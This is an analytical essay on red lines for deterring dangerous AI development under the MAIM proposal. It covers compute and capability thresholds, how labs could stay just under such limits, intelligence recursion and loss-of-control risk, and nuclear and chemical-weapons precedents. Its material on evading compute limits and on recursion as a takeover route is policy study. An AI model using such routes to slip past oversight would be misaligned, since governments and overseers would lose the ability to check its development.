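A developer could also split one training run across many sites. The draft's limits would still apply, because it counts the computation in the whole run and treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But the chips may be hard to find. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a 10²⁴ run lasting 100 days needs about 117 H100s, which would fit into eight groups of no more than 16. A 10²⁶ run of the same length needs about 11,700, or more than 700 such groups, which would be much harder to hide. Real projects would need more chips, because some would sit idle waiting for data from distant sites.

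The draft bans research into decentralized training for this reason. Scattering the chips would also make sabotage harder. Abecassis notes that an attacker would have trouble disabling different kinds of hardware run by several organizations.

### Computation after pre-training

Pre-training is the initial run in which a model learns general patterns from large datasets. Developers then improve the model through post-training, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation would. For early reasoning models, the estimated gain was equivalent to about a tenfold increase on some benchmarks. With a tenfold gain, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform as well as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP without the improvement.

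MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on each post-training run. Its definitions do not specify whether developers must add up the computation used in successive runs on the same model. If not, a developer could make large changes to a model through a series of runs that each stay just below the limit.

Computation used to run a model, called inference, is harder to limit because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged and so is not training. A reasoning model can work longer on a problem before it answers, and a company can run many copies at once. A state could therefore get more out of a permitted model by using more computation to run it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this trend as an early sign that their approach may become less reliable.

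Their draft sets no FLOP ceiling on inference. As of August 2025, they thought that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, but more capable models have appeared since. They also concede that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. This is a serious problem for using a training limit as a proxy for MAIM's red line, because an intelligence recursion would consist partly of running existing models, and a laboratory could begin one without first starting a prohibited training run.

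### How a fixed limit erodes

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit gives less protection each year. If a project needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year, it will need 10²⁶/9, or about 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, in two years. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, it will need 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8×10²⁴ FLOP. A government that still watched only for runs of at least 10²⁶ FLOP would miss the project in both cases.

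The table shows how this affects the number of chips a watching state has to find, again using the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Annual fall in computation needed | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 100-day run | Years until the project needs only 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 11,700 | Never |
| 3× | 1.1×10²⁵ | 1,300 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 2.8×10²⁴ | 325 | 2.6 |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 117 | 2.0 |
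| 50× | 4×10²² | 5 | 1.2 |

The project starts at a size that intelligence agencies could probably find. After two years at the threefold rate, it needs only about 1,300 chips, close to the size at which Scher and colleagues become unsure whether agencies could find it.

The threefold and sixfold rates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *GATE* (2025), its model of AI automation, repeats a 2024 finding that the computation needed by language models halves roughly every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold as a central estimate. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and then assumed that

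*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is the capability score, *F* is training computation, *k* measures how much capability extra computation buys, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of LLaMA models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

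The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because *k* differed across the three families. The range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and other estimates don't narrow it much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found about threefold, but based this on the price of running models rather than the computation used to train them. The review by Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reached its much higher figure by tracking the models that matched each capability level with the least computation.

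These rates might overstate how fast a strict cap would erode, because they come from years when research was unrestricted and training runs kept growing. Epoch AI describes small experiments in which the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10¹⁶. If this pattern holds at much larger scales, some of the measured progress came from using better designs in bigger runs, and developers under a cap would get less of it. A MAIM line without a research ban would probably erode faster than MIRI's.

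Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold annual fall in the computation needed, this would make the same capability about 15 times cheaper after two years. Governments could keep lowering their limits, but Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt that governments could monitor these machines and think it would be wrong to try.

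### What an early line forbids

An early threshold stops much harmless and valuable work. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. None was a superintelligence, but the MIRI draft would bar developers from training similar models without an exemption. It would also stop work on better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, potentially for decades. The technical body could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but someone would have to decide in advance which projects deserved an exemption.

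Scher and colleagues acknowledge the lost benefits, the costs to industry and financial markets, and the risk that governments would abuse their new powers. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies accepting these harms. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or expects clearer warning signs later, could reasonably prefer a higher limit.

A low limit could also make the threat less credible. A government might have to threaten a military strike over a training run no larger than DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. Its rival could easily doubt that the government would risk war to stop another model of that size. A higher limit would make the threat more credible but leave less time to act before a violation produced something dangerous.

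## Thresholds based on what AI systems can do

Limits on chips and computation are only proxies for the abilities that governments fear, and they become worse proxies as algorithms improve. A government could instead base its threat on the abilities themselves, or on what a developer does with them.

A capability threshold depends on what a system can do, such as break into well-defended computers, while an activity threshold depends on how a developer is using its systems. Intelligence recursion, the main red line in the MAIM proposal, is an activity, so a laboratory could have a model able to run its research without crossing that line, as long as it kept people in charge. An activity reveals more about a developer's intentions than a capability does, but it begins later, so rivals have less time to respond.

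### Intelligence recursion

The MAIM proposal illustrates recursion with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. A developer that made 10,000 copies would have the raw labor of a million researchers. Progress would speed up by much less than that, because the copies would have to share chips and wait for experiments, but even a small fraction of that speedup could be dramatic. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month".

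They favor this line partly because recursion could produce either of the outcomes rivals fear, an overwhelming lead or a loss of control. Companies also openly plan for recursion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make smarter ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think a government could easily justify disrupting a huge fleet of AIs that was engineering the next generation by itself. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks predicted that a recursion would take months and be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". It would probably be harder to discern than he suggests. Thousands of AIs doing research would need a lot of chips, but a large company already runs many AI agents for its customers and staff, and an outsider might not notice that some of them had begun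 directing research. If the recursion lasted only weeks, rivals might also notice too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as the threshold, transparency measures could help states commit to earlier thresholds with wider safety margins. These measures would help only after rivals had accepted them.

### Cyberattack and virology

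MIRI notes that an appendix to the MAIM paper lists "critical capabilities", including "highly sophisticated cyberattack", "expert-level virology" and autonomous AI research. Developers can test for the first two more directly than for recursion, by having a model try to break into software or solve problems that virologists solve. But it is less clear that a high score on these tests would justify sabotage.

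Virology abilities are harder to fit into MAIM. In the proposal, the main concern is keeping them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. If a rival government already employs good virologists and keeps an expert virology model under tight control, other states have little more to fear from that government than before. The danger grows if the rival releases the model or lets someone steal it. The rival's own population would then be at risk too, so other states could reasonably start by asking for better safeguards.

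Cyber capability is closer to the central fear behind MAIM, because a government could use it directly against a rival. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that little separates an acceptable use, such as autonomous software development, from a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. The same skill is also useful for defense, since a company can find and fix flaws in its own software. Testing how well a model finds flaws therefore doesn't reveal whether its owner intends to fix them or exploit them.

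Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, so they may also cross a capability threshold without expecting to. A threat can discourage a company from choosing to do something, but it is much less useful against a result the company didn't foresee. To be safe, the company would have to stop well before the threshold without knowing how close it was.

Test results also go out of date, because a finished model can gain abilities through post-training or "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. A model that fails a cyberattack test in January might pass it in June. A state relying on such tests would have to repeat them and try to anticipate what better scaffolding could achieve.

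### Approaching the line in small steps

Delaney calls recursive self-improvement "quite fuzzy and continuous" as a red line, which makes it easy to approach by salami slicing. A laboratory might first let AI agents fix bugs, then run experiments overnight, then choose the next experiment while a researcher reads a weekly summary. Each step would save money and look much like the one before. Ordinary competition would push the laboratory in this direction even if it had no plan to evade a threat.

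Some simple mathematics shows which steps matter most. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If AI takes over a share *a* of the time that research used to require, and does that part *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

The table uses the pace in MAIM's illustration, *k* = 100.

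| Share of the work that AI takes over | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2× |
| 80% | 4.8× |
| 95% | 17× |
| 99% | 50× |
| 100% | 100× |

This is a simplification that assumes human and automated steps happen one after another and the laboratory never runs short of chips. But it gives some support to MAIM's choice of threshold, because most of the speedup comes when research is almost fully automated, so a smooth rise in automation could speed up research rather suddenly.

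A laboratory could speed up its research greatly without crossing a threshold of full autonomy. If people still did 1 percent of the work, the research could go 50 times faster. Raising the automated share from 95 to 99 percent would roughly triple the speed, and a foreign intelligence service would have great difficulty telling those two levels apart.

A government could instead set its threshold at a certain speedup in research, say tenfold, regardless of how many people remained involved. This threshold would be closer to what the government fears, but applying it would require knowing how fast research would have gone without the AI, which nobody can observe directly.

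Another response is to drop the single threshold and use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder as warnings. A rival that advanced in small steps would then face small disruptions along the way. The deterring state wouldn't have to wait for one decisive step, but it would have to act repeatedly on evidence of minor changes, and each action would add to the risk of a mistake.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

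AI researchers are divided over whether red lines would work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had formerly worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers found seven of the 25 through their publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

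The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, when crossed, should "trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". This definition is broader than MAIM's, since the response could be a new law or a voluntary pause. The interviews therefore show whether researchers think a useful red line for automated research is possible, but not whether they would support sabotage.

Even participants who supported red lines expected difficulties, and almost all participants favored measures to make AI development more transparent. Of the 25 participants, 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, so a lack of concern doesn't explain the doubts about red lines very well.

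A common worry was that a precise line measures the wrong thing. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a laboratory might reach it without being near a recursion, or begin a recursion without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better but is hard to measure. One researcher at a frontier company noted that even an improved compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) could count as self-improvement under a loose definition, and expected verification to be "a nightmare".

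Participants also doubted that anyone could set a line at the right time, neither so early that it would stop useful work nor so late that it would offer no protection. Another researcher at a frontier company thought that AI might become able to automate research and the result might not be "that big of a deal", in which case a ban would look silly in hindsight. A former researcher at a frontier company, however, compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a reasonable argument for accepting a crude line, because rivals who don't trust each other's judgment may prefer a rule that both can understand, even if it is sometimes wrong.

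Field and colleagues also cite a different line, from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". This line depends on whether people have given permission, while MAIM's depends on how much of the research they still do. If a company had one manager approve a year of automated research, it might satisfy the Beijing rule but would cross MAIM's line.

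The interviews also suggest that the danger may become harder to see from outside. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for a similar expectation, 17 of 25, and does not explain the difference. Participants who expected internal use most often cited competition, since a released model would help other companies do research too. Those who expected release mostly cited the companies' need for revenue. The forecasting researcher thought that heavy internal-only use of very advanced systems would itself indicate fast progress. A foreign government might therefore treat an unusual gap in a company's releases as a warning, although the company could just be having trouble with its next model.

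A rival also may not share MAIM's premise. A professor from China told the interviewers that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money. This is one person's impression, but if Chinese officials think the same way, they are unlikely to threaten anyone over a recursion.

The study is more useful for the objections it collected than for its counts. The sample was small and not random, and about 86 percent of those invited did not take part. The lead author identified the themes alone, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify participants' positions for its charts. The interviews took place before companies published the 2026 measurements of how much of their research AI does.

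### Measuring automation from the inside

OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has reached an early stage of automated research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time.

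The ratio compares hours of activity, and an agent's hour may achieve much less or much more than a person's, so it doesn't show that AI does about three-quarters of OpenAI's research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the agents' output.

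OpenAI's other figures are also hard to turn into a threshold. Its researchers were each running more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks. The company calls its measurement efforts preliminary and expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly hold up the rest.

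OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Rivals can therefore learn from OpenAI's announcements roughly when it hopes to approach a recursion. But OpenAI says that humans would supervise the system. If they did, the company could reach its goal and still argue that its research was not fully autonomous.

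Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. Fifteen participants in the interview study had drawn much the same distinction, and many of them expected ideas to be harder to automate than execution. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard.

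According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck. Anthropic also has an index of how much of its research Claude "leads", but it has found no sustained twofold acceleration. These findings are compatible. By Amdahl's law, if AI does its part of the work far faster than people did, an overall speedup below two means that people used to spend less than about half their time on that part. Writing code may be a part of that size. If AI is only a few times faster than people, its part could have taken more of their time and the overall speedup would still be below two. A government with a threshold for AI's share of the work could therefore find its threshold crossed well before research had sped up much.

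Outside experts have found automated research difficult to judge, even with a company's help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, but METR thought the results were poor evidence because of the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

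METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. This criticism also applies to MAIM's red line, since a state that waited for fully autonomous research before acting could miss much of the speedup. The assessment was also soon outdated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

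METR's best-known measure of progress is the length of task that an AI agent can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. One frontier-company researcher in the interview study assumed that this length doubles about every four months and thought 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. At that rate, AI agents would reach them in 20 months, around spring 2027. A forecast like this could help a government decide when to watch more closely. But METR has had difficulty measuring the newest models, so there may be no reliable measurement when an AI system reaches such a milestone.

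If developers and outside evaluators with access can't agree on how automated a laboratory is, a foreign intelligence service probably won't do better. Even if it stole all these figures, it would still have to decide what they meant. A few events would be easier to recognize. A nonprofit researcher in the interview study suggested watching for an AI that trains a 7-billion-parameter model with very little human help. A spy could report such a demonstration fairly clearly, but it would prove only that the laboratory could automate one project, not that it had started a recursion.

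### OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous abilities. This is a rough test of a capability threshold, because OpenAI's category resembles the "highly sophisticated cyberattack" on MAIM's list and other governments could learn without spying that the company believed Astra had reached it.

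The announcement came too late for a state that wanted to prevent the capability, because the model already existed. Sabotage might still have interrupted its use or destroyed some copies. OpenAI had reported preliminary evidence on August 7, so even the developer, with full access to the model, took several weeks to go from suspicion to a firm statement.

OpenAI's response to the August evidence also suggests how a laboratory might adapt to a narrow attack. The company required its staff to run Astra in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent, but other models received 17.2 percent more, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These restrictions were voluntary, and OpenAI presumably wanted its staff to keep working. Still, if a rival disabled one model without damaging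 the chips, the laboratory might switch to another model within a week.

It is unclear whether any foreign government treated the announcement as a reason to act. A lack of public reaction would be weak evidence against MAIM. As far as is publicly known, Astra did not cross a line that any government had declared. A state that did respond might begin with espionage or sabotage and keep it secret. A government might also see OpenAI's rating as a company's safety warning rather than as part of an American bid for sole control of superintelligence. To deter the next model of this kind, a state would have to tell Washington beforehand whether a Critical rating alone would provoke a response or whether that would also depend on who could use the model and for what.

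## Declared and deliberately ambiguous red lines

A government that has chosen a threshold must decide how much of it to reveal. It can announce an exact line, such as a number of chips in one place, or say only that it will not tolerate a certain kind of dangerous behavior. It must also decide whether to say in advance how it would respond. Most of the evidence about these choices comes from nuclear and chemical weapons and from territorial disputes.

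### What an exact line gains and costs

An exact red line makes it easier for both sides to agree that the rival has crossed it. The rival can't plausibly claim a misunderstanding, and the threatening government's own voters and allies can see whether it carries out its threat. Backing down is politically harder for a leader who has drawn such a line in public, so the rival has more reason to believe the threat.

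Many threats are not credible on their own. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compares Churchill's promise that the British would fight on the beaches with Britain's declaration of war over Germany's attack on Poland. Nobody supposed that Churchill had to calculate whether to defend Britain, whereas fighting for Poland was a matter of policy. A threat to sabotage a foreign AI laboratory is closer to the commitment to Poland, because the rival can easily imagine the threatening government deciding at the last moment that the project isn't worth a conflict.

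The main drawback of declaring a red line is that the rival also learns how far it can safely go. Schelling compared this to telling a child not to go in the water, after which the child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. The website Athenarium uses this example to explain salami tactics.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman studied the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and seizures of territory since 1918. He found that states in a crisis often look for gaps in the opponent's red line and take as much as they can without openly firing on the opponent, rather than trying to convince it that they are more willing to fight. In Berlin, Soviet forces closed the land routes to the western half of the city, and the Western powers flew supplies in. Neither side could stop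 the other without shooting first.

Altman describes four weaknesses that make a line easy to exploit. It may be imprecise, arbitrary (drawn where there is no natural break), incomplete (leaving another route open) or impossible to verify. Making a line precise fixes only the first. For example, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training is precise, but it is arbitrary, hard for outsiders to verify, and incomplete if a laboratory can get similar results by running existing models for longer.

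A government that draws an exact line also loses freedom of action. In *When Redlines Fail*, written as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, Altman and Powers (2022) opposed abandoning red lines but warned that an adversary can ignore one, leaving the United States to carry out its threat or back down. President Kennedy faced this problem in 1962. In September he publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, after Moscow had already decided to send them. When he learned in October that the missiles were there, he told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that the United States didn't care. Having drawn the line, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

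But failing to punish a crossing may not destroy a government's credibility immediately. Altman argues that the violator fears retaliation for a short time afterward, and that the government can use this period to demand concessions. On October 27, 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy didn't strike back, but that evening his brother Robert cited the growing pressure to retaliate when he pressed the Soviet ambassador for a quick settlement. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles. Fear of retaliation was only part of the reason, since Kennedy had also secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

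### What ambiguity gains and costs

If the rival doesn't know where the red line is, it may stay well away. Ambiguity also lets the threatening government overlook a minor violation, or wait for better evidence, without visibly breaking a promise. That flexibility is a considerable advantage for a state watching an AI project from abroad, since much of its evidence will be poor.

The danger of an ambiguous red line is that the rival will guess wrong about what it covers. Athenarium recounts Schelling's example of the Berlin Wall. The West was committed to Berlin, but it was unclear whether that meant opposing a wall by force. The Soviets probably expected a lenient interpretation, and they were right. Saddam Hussein may have made a similar guess in July 1990, when the American ambassador told him that Washington had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait. He invaded eight days later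 and ended up at war with the United States. Historians disagree about whether a firmer warning would have stopped him.

Whether ambiguity discourages a rival more than an exact line does depends partly on the punishment. Suppose that an AI project's progress runs from 0 to 100, that its government values each point at 1, and that the government keeps what it has gained even if a rival punishes it. If the rival announces a line at 80, the government stops just short of it whenever the punishment costs more than the remaining 20 points. Now suppose the rival reveals only that its line is somewhere between 60 and 100, with every value equally likely. Going from 60 to *x* gains *x* − 60 points, but brings a punishment *K* with probability (*x* − 60)/40. The expected net gain is

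(*x* − 60)(1 − *K*/40),

which is positive if *K* is below 40 and negative if it is above.

| Cost of the punishment | Exact line at 80 | Undisclosed line between 60 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Stops just short of 80 | Stops at 60 |
| 30 | Stops just short of 80 | Goes all the way to 100 |

In this example, ambiguity works better than an exact line if the punishment is severe, but much worse if the punishment is mild. The numbers are made up, and a cautious government would stop earlier than in this example. But the result is awkward for MAIM, because its escalation ladder is supposed to start with mild sabotage.

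A government can also be clear about what it forbids and vague about what it will do. Altman thinks states often get the best results this way. In his September warning, Kennedy listed what the Soviets must not put in Cuba and said only that "the gravest issues would arise" if they did. Data on threats of economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000 offer some support. About 74 percent of the threats specified the demand, while 47 percent specified the consequence, and threats with specific demands succeeded more often. This correlation may not be causal, since governments may find it easier to be specific when they are asking for something small.

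### Netanyahu's line on enriched uranium

On September 27, 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. He wanted other countries to help stop Iran before it had enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb. Power reactors usually use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Iran was enriching some of its uranium to 20 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Analysts generally took the line to mean about 240 to 250 kilograms of the 20 percent material in gas form, enough for one weapon after further enrichment.

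President Obama had drawn his line later in the process, at an Iranian nuclear weapon. Hymans and Gratias argue that Netanyahu, by drawing his line at the capability to make one, treated a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium as essentially equivalent to a bomb. Obama's line left more time for diplomacy, but the last steps of building a weapon can take place in small workshops that are much harder to find than an enrichment plant.

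The Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned in February about naming only one indicator. The Obama administration had singled out enrichment above 90 percent as decisive, which gave the impression that it would tolerate warhead design, weapons testing and violations of inspection rules.

Iran stayed below Netanyahu's line. It kept enriching uranium to 20 percent but converted some of it from gas to oxide for reactor fuel, so the remaining stock was still under 200 kilograms in November 2013. Iran then agreed, in an interim deal with the United States and five other powers, to stop enriching to 20 percent and to dilute or convert what it had. By then it had installed thousands more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, including about a thousand of a faster model, and could have turned a given stock into weapons-grade uranium sooner. A quantity that left a comfortable margin in 2012 therefore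 left a smaller one a year later.

This is good evidence that a state can keep expanding a program just below an exact line, but weaker evidence that the line restrained Iran, which was under heavy sanctions and had begun converting the gas before the speech. Two weeks after the speech, Singh (2012) observed in *Defining Our Red Lines* that Iran had long expanded its program carefully enough to avoid a full conflict with the West. He thought that red lines could help diplomacy and prevent war, and that Iran would struggle to remain this cautious in the final stage.

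Others thought it was a mistake to focus on red lines. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic 2016) argued that Western governments preferred tangible indicators and paid too little attention to what Iran wanted. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* warned that governments were damaging their own credibility by constantly moving their lines. The debate continued in August 2024, when *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha 2024) urged Washington to identify, declare and enforce a line. A month earlier, American intelligence had reported that Iran's activities put it in a better position to produce a nuclear device if it chose to. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

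### Obama's line on chemical weapons

Obama's best-known red line was less exact than people tend to remember. On August 20, 2012, he told reporters that he would change his "calculus" on Syria if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He didn't say how many weapons would cross the line or how he would respond.

Reports of small chemical attacks followed in the spring of 2013. In June the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, and promised more support for the opposition. On August 21 there was a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs, which the American government estimated killed 1,429 people. Obama prepared a military strike but announced ten days later that he would first ask Congress to authorize it. Congress seemed likely to refuse, but before it voted, the United States and Russia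 agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. By mid-2014 Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

Critics treat President Obama's red line on Syrian chemical weapons as the standard example of a leader losing credibility by not enforcing a line. The line failed to deter the 2013 sarin attack, and its vagueness may have contributed. Earlier, smaller attacks had brought only a limited response, so Syrian commanders could have concluded that Washington would tolerate a larger one. But the threat of a strike also helped secure Syria's agreement to give up its chemical weapons, which bombing could not have achieved because airstrikes would have left most of the stockpile intact. This fits Altman's argument that a government can bargain with a threat it has not yet carried out. Syria kept some of its weapons, however, and in April 2017 its forces used sarin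 again, after which President Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian air base.

### American ambiguity over Taiwan

The United States has been deliberately vague about defending Taiwan since 1979, when it transferred diplomatic recognition to Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act of that year provides for arms sales to Taiwan and treats any attempt to settle its future by force as a matter of "grave concern". It doesn't commit American forces to fight. President Biden said several times that they would, and each time his officials said the policy had not changed.

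A large-scale attack on Taiwan is a fairly clear red line for the United States, whose policy is vague mainly about how it would respond. According to MIRI's David Abecassis, the response could include military intervention and severe economic consequences. Washington also wants to restrain Taiwan, whose leaders might be more willing to declare independence if they were certain of American protection.

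American policy is less clear about pressure short of an invasion, which China has increased. Since 2022, Chinese military aircraft have regularly crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait, an unofficial boundary they rarely crossed before. China has not invaded, which is consistent with successful deterrence. But it is hard to know how much of this restraint is due to American ambiguity, because an invasion across the strait would be difficult and do China severe harm even if the United States stayed out.

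### Whether AI deterrence needs exact lines

Abecassis mainly criticizes MAIM for lacking clear lines that states can monitor. He doesn't seem to demand equal clarity about the response, since he illustrates his framework with Taiwan. He notes that even there, an aggressor can advance in small steps, making it hard to show that it has crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM has a useful red line, intelligence recursion, and that deterrence doesn't require highly precise lines drawn in advance. They define deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk. They say exact lines, deliberate ambiguity and regular talks can each do this, and recommend using all three.

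One deliberately ambiguous red line covers attacks on the American power grid. Generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody has specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the grid.

This example supports a narrower conclusion than Hendrycks and Khoja need. A state that blacks out American cities knows it has committed a hostile act, even if it is unsure whether the damage is bad enough to provoke nuclear retaliation. But a company that lets AI agents choose more of its experiments may think it is only improving its business. The possible punishment for attacking the grid is also enormous, and in the arithmetic above, ambiguity works best when the punishment is enormous. Even so, American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state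 hackers had gained access to critical infrastructure networks and were positioning themselves to disrupt them in a crisis. The vague threat did not prevent these intrusions, though it may have deterred a blackout.

Hendrycks and Khoja's other example comes from law, where terms such as "reasonable" are intentionally imprecise and still constrain behavior. They consider tax law, which relies much more on exact rules, especially fragile. The same concern applies to exact thresholds for AI, since a laboratory facing a limit on chips or training computation would have the same incentive as a taxpayer to rearrange its affairs just enough to comply.

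But "reasonable" has a usable meaning largely because courts have applied it to thousands of disputes. A driver can learn from earlier cases and from how other people drive, and an independent judge decides whether the driver was careless. A state accused of pursuing superintelligence would have few precedents to consult, and its accuser would also be the judge. Courts also tolerate less vagueness when the penalties are severe. In the United States, they can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits.

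Delaney writes that it is unclear exactly what a Russian aircraft or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it expected no punishment at all. Likewise, he argues, uncertainty about when China would begin sabotage could discourage the United States from racing at full speed.

AI research has no equivalent of the border that makes an airspace violation easy to define. In November 2015, after complaining about earlier incursions, Turkey shot down a Russian bomber that it said had spent 17 seconds in its airspace. Russia disputed that the plane had crossed the border, but both governments knew what would count as a violation.

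Delaney also argues that a state can reveal its red line by enforcing it, starting with limited sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also see early escalation as a way to send a message, but as a fallback if other communication fails.

After limited sabotage, a laboratory could know that a rival objects to its work but not which part. Suppose a laboratory doubles its number of chips, begins training a larger model and stops requiring human approval for experiments in the same month. If a cyberattack then interrupts the training run, the laboratory might conclude that the attacker objected to the model's size, when the attacker was worried about the lack of human approval. A private explanation would help, but the attacker would have to admit responsibility to give one.

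Ambiguity would probably work better after some years of talks and incidents, once governments had a shared sense of which activities alarmed their rivals. Until then, Abecassis's argument for clearly defining the forbidden act is stronger, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the definition doesn't have to be a number. A government could adopt something like the Beijing meeting's rule against AI systems improving themselves without human approval, while leaving open how it would respond to a violation. The rival's officials could then ask their companies about that specific activity, although compliance would still be hard to verify.

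### A proposal for ambiguous European thresholds

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" AI deterrence would have European states declare thresholds first. It adapts MAIM to support a much larger plan, in which a new international organization would gather most of the computing power used for frontier AI in a few secure facilities. Perhaps 30 percent of member states, acting together, could shut the facilities down with remote off-switches, and in extreme cases one state could attack a facility by itself.

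To pressure other countries into joining, France, Britain and the EU would announce "ambiguous but justifiable" thresholds in advance. One would be using AI to automate a substantial part of AI research outside a cooperative framework. Others would be too little transparency about computing power, or an attempt by a leading state to gain an advantage that others could not easily reverse. The three would also publish an escalation ladder, starting with measures such as market restrictions and cyberattacks and possibly ending in missile strikes.

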